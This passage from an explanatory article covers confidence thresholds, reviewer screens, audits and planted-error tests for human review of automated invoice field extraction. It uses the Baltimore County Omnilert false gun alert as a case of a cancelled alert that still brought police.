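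None of these experiments involved documents. Comparing a printed amount with an extracted one is probably easier than comparing two faces, so reviewers may catch most misread digits. They may miss more errors when they have to choose between "Total" and "Balance due", because they will already have seen the extractor's answer.

### What should the reviewer see?

A reviewer needs to see the extracted value beside its location on the page, with the rest of the page visible. On the invoice from the earlier section, the extractor returned the total (1,482.50) instead of the balance due (1,182.50). If the screen shows only the "Total" line, the digits match and the reviewer will probably approve the value. The whole page also shows the deposit and the balance due.

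The screen should also show why the value needs review. "The page also lists a balance due of 1,182.50" is more useful than "low confidence" because it gives the reviewer a specific question to answer. But a specific reason can narrow the reviewer's attention, so the instructions should still require the reviewer to check the whole value, including its currency and sign.

Whether to show the raw score is less obvious. In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 75 people saw the program's suggestion for every pair and a similarity percentage for half of the pairs. The percentage raised performance by only 1.1 points, and only when the program was right. It did not help participants reject wrong suggestions. It also made them more certain of their answers.

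Showing reviewers a score without a suggested answer might work better. A 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues, which Kokje's team discusses, found that people's responses were less biased when they saw only the similarity score than when they saw only "match" or "mismatch". But a reviewer normally sees the extracted value, so adding a score is closer to the third experiment.

The program's similarity scores tended to be near its cut-off when it was wrong. A gate could have sent pairs with scores near the cut-off to a person, even though showing the scores to participants did not help.

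Hiding the score lets the company mix audited fields into the queue without revealing which ones the gate accepted. The best argument for showing it is that a low score might make a reviewer look more carefully. Kokje's experiment does not rule this out, because participants saw all the pairs, not only the doubtful ones. However, a reviewer already knows that a field in the queue needs checking.

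For critical fields, the company can also hide the extracted value and have the reviewer type it from the page, as annotators do when they label a sample. Kokje and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong suggestions if they decide for themselves first, but early face-matching studies found no significant effect on overall accuracy. Typing takes longer, so it makes more sense for bank account numbers than for reference numbers.

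### A cancelled alert that still brought police

Even a correct review can fail to prevent harm if other people can act on the original result. On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a camera system mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. The school district uses the system, Omnilert, to look for weapons in its security camera images.

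People reviewed the image twice and reached opposite conclusions. Omnilert's monitoring team went first. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image closely resembled a gun, so the team verified it and forwarded it to the district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
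| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The district's timeline puts the cancellation of the alert about 17 minutes before the police arrived, and the students also say in their lawsuit that officials cancelled it within two minutes. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* instead places the cancellation after the search.

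The police came because the principal acted on the original alert. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal said they noticed the message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

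Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The district says notifications to staff outside its safety team were only for awareness, but the message gave the principal enough information to call for help. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

Four students sued in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. If 90% was a typical rating, it was far higher than the chance that an alert needed a police response. The rating may have referred to something else, such as the presence of a gun-shaped object.

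Omnilert said in a statement to WMAR-2 News, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Similarly, a value rejected in an invoice pipeline should stay blocked until an authorized person reopens it. The payment system should also take values only from the record that contains the reviewer's decision. If the software emails a flagged total to the accounts team while a reviewer is still checking it, someone may pay the wrong amount from the email.

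### What happens when the queue gets too long?

A company with too few reviewers can shorten the queue by lowering the threshold. Suppose it processes 2,000 fields a day, with the same scores and accepted errors as the 2,000 labelled fields in the previous section. A gate at 0.97 accepts 900 fields, including 14 errors, and sends the other 1,100 to review. Suppose those 1,100 contain 200 errors, but reviewers have time to check only 800 fields carefully. The table compares four responses, assuming that careful reviewers miss 10% of errors and hurried ones miss 20%:

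| Response | Fields to review | Errors accepted by the gate | Errors missed in review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.97 and add reviewers | 1,100 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Lower the gate to 0.95 | 800 | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Keep 0.97 and hurry | 1,100 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Lower the gate to 0.90 | 500 | 45 | 17 | 62 |

Lowering the gate to 0.90 nearly doubles the errors that reach the accounts, but the company's usual reports would probably look better because the queue is less than half as long and reviewers make 152 corrections a day instead of 180. Only an audit of accepted fields would show that their error rate has risen from about 1.6% to 3%.

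Keeping the threshold and having reviewers work faster can be worse than lowering the threshold slightly. The 20% miss rate is invented, but Kokje and colleagues note that people match faces less accurately under time pressure.

If the company can't add reviewers, it should first stop reviewing fields where errors cost little. During a shortage, each review costs more because it delays the review of another field. Under the earlier cost rule, doubling the review cost from \$0.50 to \$1 lowers the threshold for a customer's reference from 0.722 to 0.444, but lowers the threshold for an amount payable only from 0.986 to 0.972. The company should record each threshold change with an end date and have someone other than the queue's manager approve it, because a temporary threshold can easily become permanent.

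### An upgrade that breaks the threshold

A better extractor can make a gate less safe. Suppose the company tests an old and a new version on the same 1,000 labelled fields:

| Score | Old version: fields | Old version: errors | New version: fields | New version: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | 100 | 0 | 700 | 5 |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 500 | 6 | 200 | 31 |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 250 | 34 | 70 | 14 |
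| Below 0.80 | 150 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 60 |

The new version of the model raises accuracy from 90% to 94%. But with the gate at 0.95, the old version passes 600 fields with six errors and the new one passes 900 with 36, so the error rate among accepted fields rises from 1% to 4%. If reviewers miss 10% of the errors they see, about 15 errors reach the accounts with the old version and 38 with the new one.

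With a threshold of 0.99, the new version reduces both the review work and the number of errors that reach the accounts. The gate accepts 700 fields with five errors, so reviewers check 300 fields instead of 400, and about 11 errors reach the accounts. The upgrade is worth making, but the company has to change the threshold at the same time.

The company should therefore store each threshold with everything that affects its meaning: the model version, prompt, output schema, score formula and any recalibration. If the running configuration differs from the stored one, the software sends every field to review. The software should request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, because a name such as "latest" can later refer to a different model.

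Testing an upgrade costs less if annotators typed the labels from the page without using the extractor's answers, because those labels work for any version. The company still needs to add recent documents as its suppliers change. After testing the new version on the labeled documents, the company can run it on live documents for a week or two without letting it approve anything.

An alarm on coverage, the share of fields accepted, can catch an unannounced upgrade before anyone labels a field. In the example, coverage jumps from 60% to 90%. The alarm would miss a drop in accuracy that leaves the scores unchanged, as happened with the darkened photographs in Ferdous's tests.

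### When a check stops working

If a field must pass a second model's check or a ledger lookup and that service is down, the gate should send the field to review, just as it should when a score is missing. Approving the field on the remaining evidence would change the rule that the company tested.

An outage can then overload the reviewers. If the check normally lets 1,200 fields a day skip review, losing it for a day adds 1,200 fields to the queue, and the reviewers in the earlier example can handle only 800. Most invoices can wait, so the software can hold them until the service returns and send only urgent ones to a person. If it switches to a backup model instead, that model needs its own tested threshold.

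### Planting errors to test the reviewers

To test its reviewers, the company can change some fields whose correct values it knows, put them in the review queue, and count how many of the errors the reviewers catch. The changes should resemble the extractor's real mistakes, such as a subtotal in place of a total or one wrong digit, because random characters would be too easy to spot.

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank individual reviewers. If an audit by the same people finds 12 errors, the best estimate of the true number is 15 (12 ÷ 0.8).

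Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Adding 20 planted errors to a queue of 1,000 fields with 200 real errors makes little difference. Adding 20 to an audit of 1,000 accepted fields with ten real errors triples the error rate, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. The software must also restore the correct values before anything reaches the payment system.

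If the detection rate is too low, the company can change the screen, allow more time or add a second review. Adelaide University reports that people matched faces more accurately when they repeated the decision. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent. In practice they will probably miss more, because some errors are hard for everyone and a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it.

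### When should automatic acceptance stop?

The company should decide in advance which audit result will switch off automatic acceptance, because managers with a long queue will be tempted to explain away a bad month. Suppose the error budget is 2% and the company audits 300 accepted fields a month. At exactly 2%, the average audit finds six errors. If the rule is to stop at seven, chance alone would stop this gate in about 39% of months. A limit of 11 is more practical:

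| True error rate | Chance of finding at least 11 errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 4% |
| 4% | 66% |
| 6% | 97% |

This rule would miss a 4% error rate in about a third of months. A warning level of nine errors helps, because the audit reaches it 85% of the time when the true error rate is 4%, but only 15% of the time when it is 2%. The company can respond to a warning with a larger audit before deciding whether to stop the gate. Like the earlier audit sizes, these figures assume independent errors.

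Rare, expensive errors need a stricter rule. For example, one wrong bank account number among the accepted fields could stop automatic acceptance of all bank account numbers, while dates and reference numbers are still accepted automatically.

Switching off the gate does not correct the fields it has already accepted. If it accepted 20,000 fields since the last good audit and 4% are wrong, about 800 errors are in the accounts. Reviewers should start with the largest payments and with any suppliers or field types that the audit identified as problems. Automatic acceptance should resume only after the company has found the cause of the errors and the gate has passed the original threshold test on newly labelled fields.
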